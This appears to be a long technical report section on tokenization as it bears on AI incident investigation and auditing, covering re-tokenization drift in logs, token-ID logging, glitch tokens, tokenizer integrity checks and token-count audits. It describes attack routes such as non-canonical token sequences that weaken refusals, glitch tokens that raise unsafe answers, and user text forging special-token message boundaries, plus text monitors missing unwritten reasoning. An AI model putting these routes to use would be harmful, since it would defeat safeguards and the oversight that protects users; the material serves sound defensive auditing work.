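Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

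## What logs and outside audits can and cannot reconstruct

Someone investigating an incident usually has only a log, and many logs hold text instead of token IDs. To find out which tokens the model received, the investigator has to encode the text again, and the result may differ from the original sequence. An activation probe avoids this problem because it works from the main model's own tokens while the model runs.

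NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, a guide to training models through a standard server interface, describes other conversions besides tokenization. The application sends the conversation to the server as structured data in JSON format, and the chat template turns that data into a string. After the tokenizer decodes the model's output, a parser sorts the text into fields such as the reasoning, the answer and any tool calls (requests to run an outside program, like a calculator).

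An application can log only the JSON it sends and the fields the server returns. On each new turn, it usually resends the whole conversation, so the model's earlier answer passes through the parser, the template and the tokenizer before the model receives it as input. An investigator who relies on these logs can therefore be wrong about what the model generated and about what it later received.

Decoding token IDs and encoding the text again, called a round trip, can change the IDs without changing the text. This change is usually harmless. The template and the parser can also change the text itself.

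### Same text, different tokens

A text log doesn't show how the model split the text into tokens. In an example from vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a model writes "HAVING" as H + AVING, but encoding the text again gives HAV + ING.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often this happens. They gave four models 256 prompts per task, sampled eight answers to each prompt, then decoded and re-encoded them. The tasks were three-digit addition and the school math problems in GSM8K, the latter with and without a chat template. The table shows the share of answers whose token IDs changed, out of 2,048 in each case.

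| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

The smallest model on GSM8K accounts for 189 of the 219 changed answers. A changed answer differed in only 2.6 tokens on average, and changed tokens made up at most 0.08% of all tokens in any setting. Re-encoding merged tokens in 201 of the 274 places where the sequences differed, moved a boundary in 65 and split tokens in 8.

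Joining text from different sources rarely changes the tokens either. Dong and Qin took 1,301 GSM8K solutions in which a calculator fills in results, and compared encoding each piece separately with encoding the whole solution at once. The tokens differed at 19 of 8,564 boundaries, each time because the encoder had merged an equals sign with the decimal point or minus sign at the start of the result.

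A text log of short English answers therefore usually reproduces the tokens. A difference is more likely in longer answers. The GSM8K answers had at most 200 tokens. If 5.2% of them change, about 41% of answers ten times as long would change, assuming the changes are independent.

Differences are also more common in other languages. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) sent each prompt to a model 100 times and looked for identical answers with different token counts. For one OpenAI model, they found such answers for at least 7% of the prompts in Turkish and Swahili. They also found that once a model had tokenized a word in a non-canonical way, it usually tokenized it the same way later in the answer. Differences can therefore add up in a long text.

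A difference in tokens can matter to an investigation even when the text is the same. Suppose a caller sends a harmful request as a non-canonical token sequence that weakens the model's refusal. The log contains an ordinary-looking request and an unsafe answer. When the investigator sends the logged text to the model, the tokenizer produces the canonical sequence and the model refuses. Without the original token IDs, the investigator can't reproduce the failure and may look for its cause in the wrong place. An activation probe run on the re-encoded text will also receive different activations from those in the incident.

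### What re-encoding does to a training update

Developers also train models on logged answers. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make the tokens of good answers more likely. If the program gets those tokens by re-encoding the logged text, it may adjust the probabilities of tokens that the model never generated.

Dong and Qin tested how much this changes a single update. Starting from the same weights, they computed one update on a batch of answers with the original tokens and another on the same answers with some tokens split in two. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on the addition task, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as using a different batch did, and splitting a third of the tokens moved it 0.945 times as far. These changes pointed partly in the same direction across batches, so they might build up during training,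 but the experiment only compared batches at the same point in training.

These results show that an update is sensitive to tokenization, but they don't show that ordinary re-encoding harms training. The smallest share of tokens split in the experiment was 3%, at least 37 times the share that changed in the round-trip test. Ordinary re-encoding also mostly merges tokens, whereas the experiment split them.

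They also trained 18 pairs of models on GSM8K answers, one model in each pair on the original tokens and the other with 10% of the tokens split. The model with the original tokens was more accurate in 14 pairs. Its average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true difference could be zero. The analysis planned in advance gave a clear advantage of 2.9 points, but it excluded two pairs in which the model with the original tokens had done badly, which favours the original tokens. Chance also had a large effect on accuracy. In pairs that differed only in the order of the training data, the difference in accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

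### When the text itself changes

LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), which describes the training software Miles, shows how a tool call can change between turns. A model might write `{"city":"Oslo"}`. The parser stores this as data, and the template writes it out for the next turn as `{"city": "Oslo"}`, with a space after the colon. The meaning is the same, but the text and tokens are different.

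According to vLLM, some parsers also correct broken JSON. The log then contains a valid tool call, although the model wrote an invalid one. An investigator counting these errors from the log would find too few.

Dong and Qin built test cases for both kinds of change. Reapplying a chat template changed the text in four of six cases, and rewriting a tool call changed it in all nine. These results show that the conversions can alter text, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice, because Dong and Qin chose the cases themselves.

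Chat templates can also remove text. According to LMSYS, the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 drop any reasoning that comes before the last user message. Some agent software sends terminal output or error messages as user messages, so the model can lose its earlier reasoning in the middle of a task. A log of the whole conversation may still contain that reasoning, and someone reading it could wrongly assume that the earlier plan was still in the model's input when the model took a harmful step.

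#### A special token that became ordinary text

Text is an especially poor record of special tokens. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use special tokens to separate their reasoning, tool calls and final answers. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models sometimes put a separator in the wrong place at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which allows fairly random choices.

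In one programming task, the model tried to read part of a file, but a stray separator became part of the tool's name. The agent software rejected the unknown name. The model treated the error as its own mistake and retried without success, then stopped trying to read those lines and ran a search instead.

The error also stayed in the conversation, because the server rebuilt each new prompt from the JSON record, which stored the separator as a plain string. Re-encoding turned that string into several ordinary tokens instead of the one reserved token. Dong and Qin found the opposite in three Llama answers, where the model had spelled out a special token in ordinary tokens and re-encoding produced the real special token. An investigator who has only the text can't tell whether the model wrote or read the special token or the ordinary tokens that spell it.

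Gupta and colleagues noticed the problem through the server's cache. A server can store its computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt begins with the same tokens. In a normal agent task, the reused share of the prompt rises towards 100% as the conversation grows, but in the affected runs it sometimes fell to zero. Operators can monitor this share without storing any text. A drop is only a first sign of the problem, because a server that clears its cache to free memory would show the same drop.

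On SWE-Bench-Verified, a programming benchmark, gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 42% to 64.64% after a fix that detected malformed output and had the model generate it again before it entered the conversation. The gain shows how much parsing errors can lower a score, but it doesn't measure the benefit of keeping the original token IDs.

### Token-in, token-out

A server can avoid the round trip by keeping the original IDs, an approach called token-in, token-out. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) reduces it to one rule, which is never to re-encode decoded tokens. The server keeps a growing list of IDs for each conversation:

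1. It encodes the first prompt and stores the IDs.
2. It adds the IDs of the model's answer exactly as the model generated them.
3. It decodes a copy of the answer for the user or for the program that runs tool calls. This text never goes back into the list.
4. When a new message or tool result arrives, the server encodes only the new material, including the special tokens around it, and adds the IDs to the list.
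5. The model continues from the list.

If $p_n$ is the prompt of call $n$, $r_n$ the model's response and $m_n$ the new material, all as token IDs, then

$$p_{n+1} = p_n \,\|\, r_n \,\|\, m_n.$$

The fourth step is the hardest, because a chat template normally formats a whole conversation. Hugging Face formats a short dummy conversation twice, with and without the new tool result, and takes the added tokens. This works only if adding a tool result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Of 19 templates tested, 18 met this condition. The exception was Qwen3's, which puts an empty reasoning block in the last model message and removes it when a tool result follows. Changing one line of the template fixes this. The test doesn't cover new user messages, which can still make a template drop earlier reasoning.

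For some models, Miles has to make small corrections where two pieces are joined. Qwen3 stops at its end-of-turn token, but its template puts a line break after that token, so Miles adds the line break. GLM-4.7 ends its turn by writing the marker for the next speaker. If a different speaker follows, Miles replaces the marker. A log should flag these corrections, or an investigator may mistake the replacement marker for something the model wrote.

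To catch errors, Miles compares its list of token IDs with the sequence the template would produce from the stored messages. It first checks that the special tokens match, then decodes the text between them and compares the strings. LMSYS accepts some differences in the text of the model's own messages as unavoidable but treats any other mismatch as a bug. Investigators can run the same comparison on a log. They would need to explain a mismatch in the special tokens or in a user's text, but a difference in token boundaries alone is usually harmless.

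Software that can record token IDs already exists. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM has had an option to return the token IDs of the prompt and the answer along with the text. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) passes token IDs through a whole training system to avoid re-encoding. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, can add the IDs to traces in OpenTelemetry, a common format for recording what a program did. Developers built these features for training, but the features also provide the data that an investigator needs.

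A service can keep token IDs without accepting them from users. Accepting them would let users send non-canonical sequences. Miles stores the list of IDs on the server under a session number, and a commercial service could do the same while accepting only text from users.

The method no longer works when software edits the history. Coding agents, for example, often replace old turns with a summary when a conversation becomes too long. The model then no longer reads the tokens it originally wrote, which makes training on the full history difficult. Logging is simpler because the server can store the complete new prompt after every edit.

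Chatzi and colleagues describe another option, canonical generation, in which the software allows only tokens that keep the sequence canonical. In the toy vocabulary, a model that has written low + e could not add "s", because the canonical form of "lowes" is low + es. In their tests, the models performed about as well as with normal generation and took about as long. A text log would then be enough to recover the tokens of an answer, but not to undo changes made by a template or a tool-call parser.

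### What an audit log should contain

To reconstruct one call to a model, an investigator needs the following records.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Token IDs of the prompt and the answer | Give the exact sequence that the model read and wrote |
| Tokenizer version and a hash of its files | Identify the right files for decoding the IDs |
| Chat template and its settings | Explain where special tokens came from and whether earlier reasoning was dropped |
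| Model version and sampling settings, such as temperature and random seed | Allow a repeat of the call |
| Decoded text | Lets people read and search the log |
| Parsed tool calls and their results | Allow a comparison between what the model wrote and what the software ran |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The operator can use it to check that a tokenizer file is the right one but not to recover a lost one, so they also have to keep the tokenizer files for as long as the logs.

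Even with all these records, repeating the call may produce a different answer because of small numerical differences. The investigator can avoid this by feeding the logged token IDs into the model instead of generating a new answer. The model then computes probabilities and activations for the sequence from the incident.

#### Storage

Adding token IDs to an uncompressed text log roughly doubles its size, because a 32-bit ID takes four bytes and an English token stands for about four bytes of text. A service that handles a billion tokens a day would store about 4 gigabytes of each per day, or 2.9 terabytes a year in total. Three bytes per ID are enough for a vocabulary of 256,000 entries, while IDs written as decimal digits with commas can take seven.

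Logging agents takes more care because each call repeats the conversation so far. If an agent makes 40 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the final sequence takes 160 kilobytes. Storing the full sequence for every call would take 3.3 megabytes, about 20 times as much. Instead, the server can store only the new tokens when a prompt begins with the previous sequence, and the whole prompt when it doesn't. The full entries also show where software edited the history.

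If storage is very tight, the server can re-encode each text when it writes the log and keep the original token IDs only if they differ from the re-encoded ones. At the highest mismatch rate Dong and Qin found, 5.2% of answers, this would add about 0.2 bytes per token instead of four. The saving would be smaller for agents, whose tool calls and edited histories often re-encode to different IDs. The method also requires keeping the exact tokenizer, which investigators will need to recreate the missing IDs.

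#### Privacy and retention

Token IDs are as sensitive as the text they stand for, because anyone with the tokenizer can decode them. The tokenizers of open models are public. Prompt IDs also include material that users never see, such as the developer's instructions and the results of tool calls.

Operators can easily overlook personal data in logged token IDs, because the IDs look like a plain list of numbers. A program that searches logs for names or card numbers won't find them in that list. If the operator removes a name from the text but leaves the IDs, anyone who decodes them can recover it. Deletion requests and access rights therefore have to cover both the text and the IDs. When the operator removes part of a sequence, a marker should take its place so that an investigator can see the record is incomplete.

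How long to keep token IDs is a trade-off, since some incidents come to light only months later. An operator could keep complete records for a short time and retain them longer only for conversations that a safeguard flagged. But this would lose the evidence in cases every safeguard missed, so a small random sample of the other conversations is also worth keeping, with strict limits on access.

### Can an outsider verify a token count?

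Outside auditors often have less information than an ordinary log contains. Chatzi and colleagues tested commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the services they used for three of the models returned the text of an answer and the token count, but not the tokens themselves. The count matters because most services charge by the token, and an auditor may also need it to check a limit on the length of a model's reasoning.

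The output text alone doesn't determine how many tokens the model generated. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that generates "Damascus" as two tokens, Dam + ascus. The provider could report Da + ma + s + cus and charge for four tokens. The text would be the same, so the user couldn't prove the overcharge.

An auditor who has the tokenizer can compute the canonical token count, but an honest provider's count may differ because a model can write the same text with different numbers of tokens. So a count slightly above the canonical one is not evidence of cheating. In one test by Chatzi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the same German sentence once with 26 tokens and once with 28. The 28-token version would cost 7.7% more. Among identical answers with different counts, the gap was as large as 15%.

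Publishing the model's probabilities would let an auditor spot tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose. But Artola Velasco and colleagues show that some over-reporting would still look plausible, ranging from 0.28% to 11.2% for a small Llama model, depending on the sampling settings.

They propose charging by the character instead, because users can count characters themselves. At 4 characters per token, a price of \$10 per million tokens would become \$2.50 per million characters. They prove that if a pricing rule adds up prices token by token and gives providers no reason to misreport, it must depend only on the characters. But the provider's costs would still depend on tokens, so it would earn less on text that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. That might give providers a reason to neglect the languages that tokenizers already handle worst.

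#### A statistical test

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developed a test for an auditor who has access to the model's token probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates the average number of tokens the model would use to write that exact text. Summing over all the tokenizations would take too long, so the method samples some of them and weights each by how likely the model is to produce it. The evidence from answer $i$ is

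$$E_i = \text{reported count} - \text{estimated average count}.$$

The auditor combines the evidence in a running score that starts at $M_0 = 1$:

$$M_i = M_{i-1}\,(1 + \lambda E_i).$$

The constant $\lambda$ determines how strongly each answer counts. If the provider is honest, $E_i$ is zero on average and the score does not tend to rise. If the provider adds tokens, the score tends to grow exponentially. The auditor flags the provider when the score exceeds $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable risk of a false accusation. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 20.

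For example, with $\lambda = 0.07$ and exactly two extra tokens in every answer, the score would grow by 14% with each answer and pass 20 after 23 answers, though real evidence is noisier. In the paper's experiments, the test detected simulated dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers and never flagged an honest one, although each audit stopped after at most 100 answers.

The main obstacle is that the test needs the model's probabilities, which the provider of a closed model would have to share. Artola Velasco and colleagues point to Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act as a precedent for such access. The passage they quote lets market surveillance authorities see the source code of high-risk AI systems when other checks have proved insufficient. That is narrower than giving an independent auditor the token probabilities of any commercial model.

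The proof that the test will detect a dishonest provider also assumes that the provider doesn't change its method of misreporting over time. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a dishonest provider could overreport tokens by 50.85% without triggering this kind of test, even when the user could read the model's full reasoning.

Hidden reasoning is even harder to check. Hoque and colleagues note that some services charge for all of a model's reasoning but show the user only a summary, so an outsider can't even compute a canonical count. They argue that an audit can't be reliable if all its evidence comes from the company under audit, and they recommend evidence that the company doesn't control, such as secure hardware that certifies what it ran, cryptographic proofs of the computation, or a third party that runs the model again. The same concern applies to token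 logs. An investigator can check that the IDs decode to the logged text, but this doesn't prove that the model generated those IDs.

Outsiders can still get some warning from a service's answers alone. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) presents a test for whether a service inflates the output it charges for, without access to the model. Of 15 real services tested, 7 showed behavior consistent with inflation. This is a reason to investigate those services, but not proof that they cheated.

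### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Auditors also run into the tokenizer when they compare how well models predict text. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text that the tokenizer encodes as $N$ tokens, to which the model assigns the total probability $P$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = P^{-1/N}.$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 16 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. But the formula averages over tokens, and a model with shorter tokens makes more predictions for the same text, each of them easier. For instance, "rd" is easy to guess after "Blue" and "bi".

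Bits per byte avoids this by dividing by the length of the text in bytes, $B$, which is the same for every tokenizer:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\log_2 P}{B} = \frac{N}{B}\,\log_2 \text{PPL}.$$

In this invented example, two models predict the same 40-byte sentence.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 20 |
| Probability of the sentence | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-44}$ |
| Perplexity per token | 16 | 4.6 |
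| Bits per byte | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Model B has a much lower perplexity than model A but is the worse predictor, because it gives the sentence only a sixteenth of the probability that model A does. The same problem affects filters that flag high-perplexity prompts, so a threshold chosen for one model doesn't carry over to another with a different tokenizer.

If a developer reports only perplexity, an auditor can convert it to bits per byte with the second form of the equation. This requires the number of tokens in the test text. The auditor can get it by running the tokenizer on the text, because evaluations normally use the canonical tokenization, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes.

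The comparison is fair only if both models predict the same original text. A tokenizer that converts capitals to lowercase gives its model an easier task. Bits per byte also can't show whether a model is better in one language or script than in another. Serbian, for example, uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and the same sentence takes almost twice as many bytes in Cyrillic. If a model assigned both versions the same probability, its bits-per-byte score would be almost twice as good for the Cyrillic version.

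## Auditing the tokenizer as a component

An investigator needs the right tokenizer to decode logged token IDs. Safety test results also apply only to a deployed system that encodes text the same way as the tested system. Encoding and decoding both depend on a few files and the library that reads them, and an auditor can inspect most of this without running the language model.

### Are these the right files?

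Training ties each token ID to a meaning. If an entry in the tokenizer's table changes afterwards, the model may receive a different word from the one the user typed, or the user may read a different word from the one the model generated. Checking the weights won't reveal the change, and a text filter on the input can miss it too, because the filter checks what the user typed.

NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* points out that tokenizer files are plain text, which people can read and edit far more easily than weights. One tokenizer may also serve hundreds of models derived from the same original model. NVIDIA recommends strict versioning and auditing of these files, especially when they come from another organization. It also recommends verifying them at run time, because the software may load a different copy from the one approved in storage.

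A service can hash every tokenizer file, including the chat template, each time it starts and compare the hashes with those of the approved release. A mismatch shows that a file has changed, but the change may not matter, since saving a file again can alter its spacing. The auditor can then load both copies and compare every entry, merge rule and setting. If they all agree, only the formatting differs. If an entry has a different ID, the operator should restore the approved file and use the logged token IDs to review the conversations since the last successful check.

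A hash can't detect an error that was already in the approved file. Ideally, strings and IDs match one to one, but common loading software doesn't enforce this. Two ordinary strings with the same ID are a serious fault, because the model receives the same input for both. Two IDs for the same string can be harmless. In Llama 2's vocabulary, for example, each plain English letter has two IDs, one as a character and one as a byte, because the vocabulary has an entry for every byte.

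### Tokens the model never learned

Even an unaltered vocabulary can contain under-trained tokens. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. When asked to repeat it, one GPT-3 model answered "distribute". Cooper and Watkins described a set of such tokens in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* in 2023. Many of them also made GPT-3 give varying answers at a temperature of zero, where the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

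Usernames are a common source of tokens that models misread. Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". The token may come from a Reddit user called davidjl123, who wrote 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards together.

A single document can put a string in the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model, to one file that demonstrates very long variable names in Java. Others came from a list of word-game solutions in Swiss German dialects. Byte-pair encoding also leaves intermediate fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" because it was a step towards " TheNitromeFan", a username. Once the longer token exists, the fragment hardly ever occurs on its own.

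These tokens matter for safeguards because their text looks normal. A filter or human reviewer sees the correct product name or username, but the model may respond as if it had received something else. Guard models also need to be checked for these tokens.

#### How to find them

Land and Bartolo's method for finding under-trained tokens starts from the model's weights. In many models, the embedding table that turns input IDs into vectors is separate from the table that produces output probabilities. During training, weight decay shrinks each input vector slightly at every step, and only tokens that occur in the text receive other updates. If each step shrank a vector by 0.01%, a vector with no other updates would have 0.7% of its original length after 50,000 steps. A very short input vector therefore suggests that its token is under-trained.

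Some models use the same table for input and output. For these, Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens that they know to be unused and call the result $u$. They then compute how far the direction of each token's vector $E_i$ is from $u$:

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\|E_i\|\,\|u\|}.$$

Training gives all tokens that never occur in the data a very low probability, which pushes their vectors in a similar direction. A small $d_i$ is therefore a warning sign that token $i$ rarely or never occurred in training. A developer who trains a new model can provide the reference by adding dummy tokens that never occur in the training data. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of multilingual tokenizers, did this.

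The weights only suggest candidates, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that should make the model repeat them. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. To see how many this method missed, they also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo v1.7 and found 191 under-trained tokens, more than 90% of which were among the original candidates.

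Glitch tokens tend to lie close together in the embedding space, so another way to find them is to look for clusters. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) presents a tool that does this. Its precision reached 99.44%, but it found only 63.20% of glitch tokens on average, so a short list of flagged tokens doesn't prove that the rest of the vocabulary is sound.

Models with the same tokenizer can differ in their under-trained tokens, so auditors have to repeat the test for each model. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" in Phi-2 and GPT-J but not in GPT-2. A list from one model is still a useful starting point for another. Land and Bartolo used candidates from open models to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights are not public, and both failed on many of them.

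#### Newer models

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) used the same approach on GPT-5, which shares most of its vocabulary with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

The gpt-oss weights were harder to interpret than those of the older models. About 936 tokens had very short vectors, but almost all of these were reserved special tokens. The strange tokens, which included Abkhaz words and phrases from Chinese spam sites, often had unusually long vectors, so a search for short ones would have missed them. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) analyzed the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found clusters of unwanted vocabulary that had probably occurred too often in training, whereas under-trained tokens occurred too rarely. An audit should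 look for both kinds of token.

The most recent large test is in *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which asked each of ten open-weight models to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. The table shows the results for five of them.

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed at least one task | Failed to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 17.2% | 9.1% |
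| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 11.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 19.5% | 9.6% |

These figures don't show that under-trained tokens have become more common. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 0.4% of the vocabulary as under-trained in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but they used a much stricter definition and left out tokens that hold part of a character. A model can also miscount the letters of a word it knows well. The larger Llama fails less often than the smaller one, although both have the same vocabulary, which suggests that the tasks partly measure general ability.

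The failures can still affect ordinary use. One model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token. In five models, about 71% of the failing tokens sampled also caused an error in at least one practical task, such as copying text exactly or completing a name in code.

#### Repairing a bad token

The obvious repair is to delete the merge rule that creates the token, so the tokenizer leaves the text in smaller pieces. Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.8-27B. It fixed 40.7% of the failing tokens but broke 6.5% of the tokens that had worked, because longer words may need the deleted merge. Without "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer can no longer build "Infrastructure".

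They had more success leaving the tokenizer alone and replacing IDs after encoding. For each failing token, a program searches for other tokens that spell the same bytes, tests the most promising ones on the model and stores the best in a table. When the failing token occurs in a prompt, the software replaces it with the stored sequence. This fixed 85.1% of the failing tokens on average and left all other tokens unchanged. It also reduced the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests containing such tokens from 23.4% to 6.1%.

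The replacement step produces a non-canonical sequence, so it has to run after any check that rejects such sequences. The log should store the IDs that the model received after the replacement. Developers have to rebuild the table whenever they change the weights or the tokenizer, which took about 20 minutes to two hours on eight A100 chips for the models in the study.

### Does the software encode text as expected?

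A tokenizer's behaviour depends on its settings and library as well as its files, so correct files don't guarantee correct behaviour. The basic test is whether encoding and then decoding a text returns the original. The test set should include accents in both Unicode forms, emoji, several scripts, tabs, line breaks and runs of spaces. The documentation should mention any intended differences. An unexplained difference means the model doesn't receive the text the user sent.

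An auditor can find other errors by decoding each token ID to a string and encoding that string again. Land and Bartolo call a token unreachable if this doesn't return the same ID. In Cohere's Command R models, they found more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, which someone had added by hand and which the model had never learned. The test has to skip tokens that hold only part of a character.

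Unreachable tokens can also show that encoding changed after training. OLMo's tokenizer had more than 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, but many of them had appeared in the model's training data. A change in version 0.14 of the tokenizers library was partly responsible. The model had apparently learned tokens that the newer software no longer produced.

#### Special tokens in user text

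Users sometimes type the characters that spell a special token, for instance when they ask about chat templates. The tokenizer should encode these characters as ordinary text. If it produces the special token's reserved ID instead, the model may treat part of a user's message as a message from someone else.

The consequences depend on what the special tokens control. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the gpt-oss models use these tokens to separate messages and, when instructions conflict, prioritize system messages over developer messages and developer messages over user messages. This ranking only works if users can't create message boundaries.

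To test whether outside text can produce special tokens, the auditor sends two conversations through the complete chat template. They are identical except that one user message in the second contains the written form of a special token. Both should produce the same number of each reserved ID. The auditor repeats the test for every special token and every source of outside text, including tool results and uploaded documents. The written characters should also appear in the decoded text, since some software might pass the ID comparison by silently deleting them.

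If the test fails, the safest fix is to encode each message separately with special-token recognition switched off, then insert the reserved IDs for the template. Deleting the markers from the text is worse because it alters legitimate questions about them.

Special tokens can also appear without anyone typing them. StarCoder2's tokenizer has no entry for the byte F1 and replaces that byte with the special token that marks the end of a text. No character in current use has this byte in its UTF-8 encoding, so the error should be rare, but a test of all 256 byte values would find it.

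Special tokens written out as text in training data also need care. Land and Bartolo found that some models had apparently learned special tokens that should have been unused, such as the mask token. They suspect that guides and code about language models contained these tokens as text, which the tokenizer converted to the reserved IDs.

#### After a library update

A library update can change how text is encoded even if no tokenizer file changes, so a hash of the files won't detect the change. Version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, released in late 2025, is a good reason to test for this. The previous version had two implementations of each tokenizer, a slow one in Python and a fast one in Rust. Hugging Face acknowledges that they sometimes behaved differently, which led to subtle bugs. Version 5 makes the Rust implementation the default and keeps the others for models that need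 them.

Such a difference caused a problem in StableLM2. Its developers had changed the tokenizer to split numbers into single digits, but a configuration error still allowed multi-digit tokens that the model had not learned. Disabling the slow implementation fixed this.

A single implementation should prevent such discrepancies in future, but a service that used the slow version may encode some texts differently after the update. Hugging Face doesn't report that any particular encoding changed, so each operator has to check its own models.

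The operator can check a tokenizer update by encoding a fixed set of texts with the old and new versions and comparing the IDs. If $n$ randomly chosen messages show no difference, the share of affected messages is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or 0.003% for 100,000 messages. A random sample contains few rare scripts or unusual symbols, so the set should also include hand-picked examples of these, along with complete conversations that pass through the chat template.

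If the IDs differ, the operator can stay on the old version or find out which version matches the model's training. Switching to a different encoding requires repeating the refusal tests and recalibrating any activation probes.

Version 5 also makes tokenizers easier to inspect. An auditor can read the normalizer, the pre-tokenization rules and the decoder directly from the tokenizer object, but often had to search through saved files in version 4.

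### What the merge order reveals about training data

A tokenizer can also provide evidence about the text it was trained on. Byte-pair encoding always joins the most frequent pair next, so the order of the merges reflects how often each pair occurred in that text. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this order to estimate how much of the text was in each language or came from each kind of source.

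Suppose the training text contains only English and program code. The merge list has three pairs, in the order shown, and the auditor counts how often each pair occurs in sample texts of equal length.

| Pair | Count in English | Count in code |
|---|---|---|
| ; + line break | 2 | 26 |
| t + h | 30 | 10 |
| ( + ) | 4 | 20 |

Let $\alpha$ be the share of English. The first pair came before the second, so it must have been at least as frequent in the mixture:

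$$2\alpha + 26(1-\alpha) \ge 30\alpha + 10(1-\alpha),$$

which means that $\alpha$ is at most 0.36. The second pair came before the third, which means that $\alpha$ is at least 0.28. Two comparisons have already narrowed the share of English to between 28% and 36%.

The full method uses up to 30,000 merges and compares each one with all the pairs that the tokenizer could have joined instead. If $c_{i,p}^{(t)}$ is the count of pair $p$ in category $i$ just before merge $t$, and $m^{(t)}$ is the pair that the tokenizer joined, then

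$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m^{(t)}}^{(t)} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}^{(t)} \quad \text{for every other pair } p.$$

The auditor's sample texts never exactly match the original training text, so some of these conditions will conflict. The program therefore looks for the shares $\alpha_i$ that violate them as little as possible.

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The typical error was about 0.015 percentage points for ten languages and about 1.3 points for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, which share most of their vocabulary. Accuracy also depends on having suitable samples. The typical error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points when the tokenizers had been trained on web text but the counts came from Wikipedia.

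Applied to commercial tokenizers, the method estimated that GPT-2's training text was 99.1% English and that GPT-3.5's was 62.6% code. It estimated that languages other than English made up 3.2% of the text for GPT-3.5, 39.0% for GPT-4o and 3.7% for the Claude 1 and 2 tokenizer. An auditor could use such figures to decide which languages need the most safety testing.

The estimates describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that web crawls made up 82% of the first Llama model's training data and books 4.5%. The merge list implies 11.3% web text and 23.1% books, so Meta probably trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. Reused tokenizers can also mislead an auditor. Llama 3's first 100,000 merges come from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so they reflect OpenAI's data. Hayase and colleagues analysed only the 27,744 merges that Meta added.

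The method also requires a public merge list and estimates only broad categories. It can't show whether a particular document was in the data.

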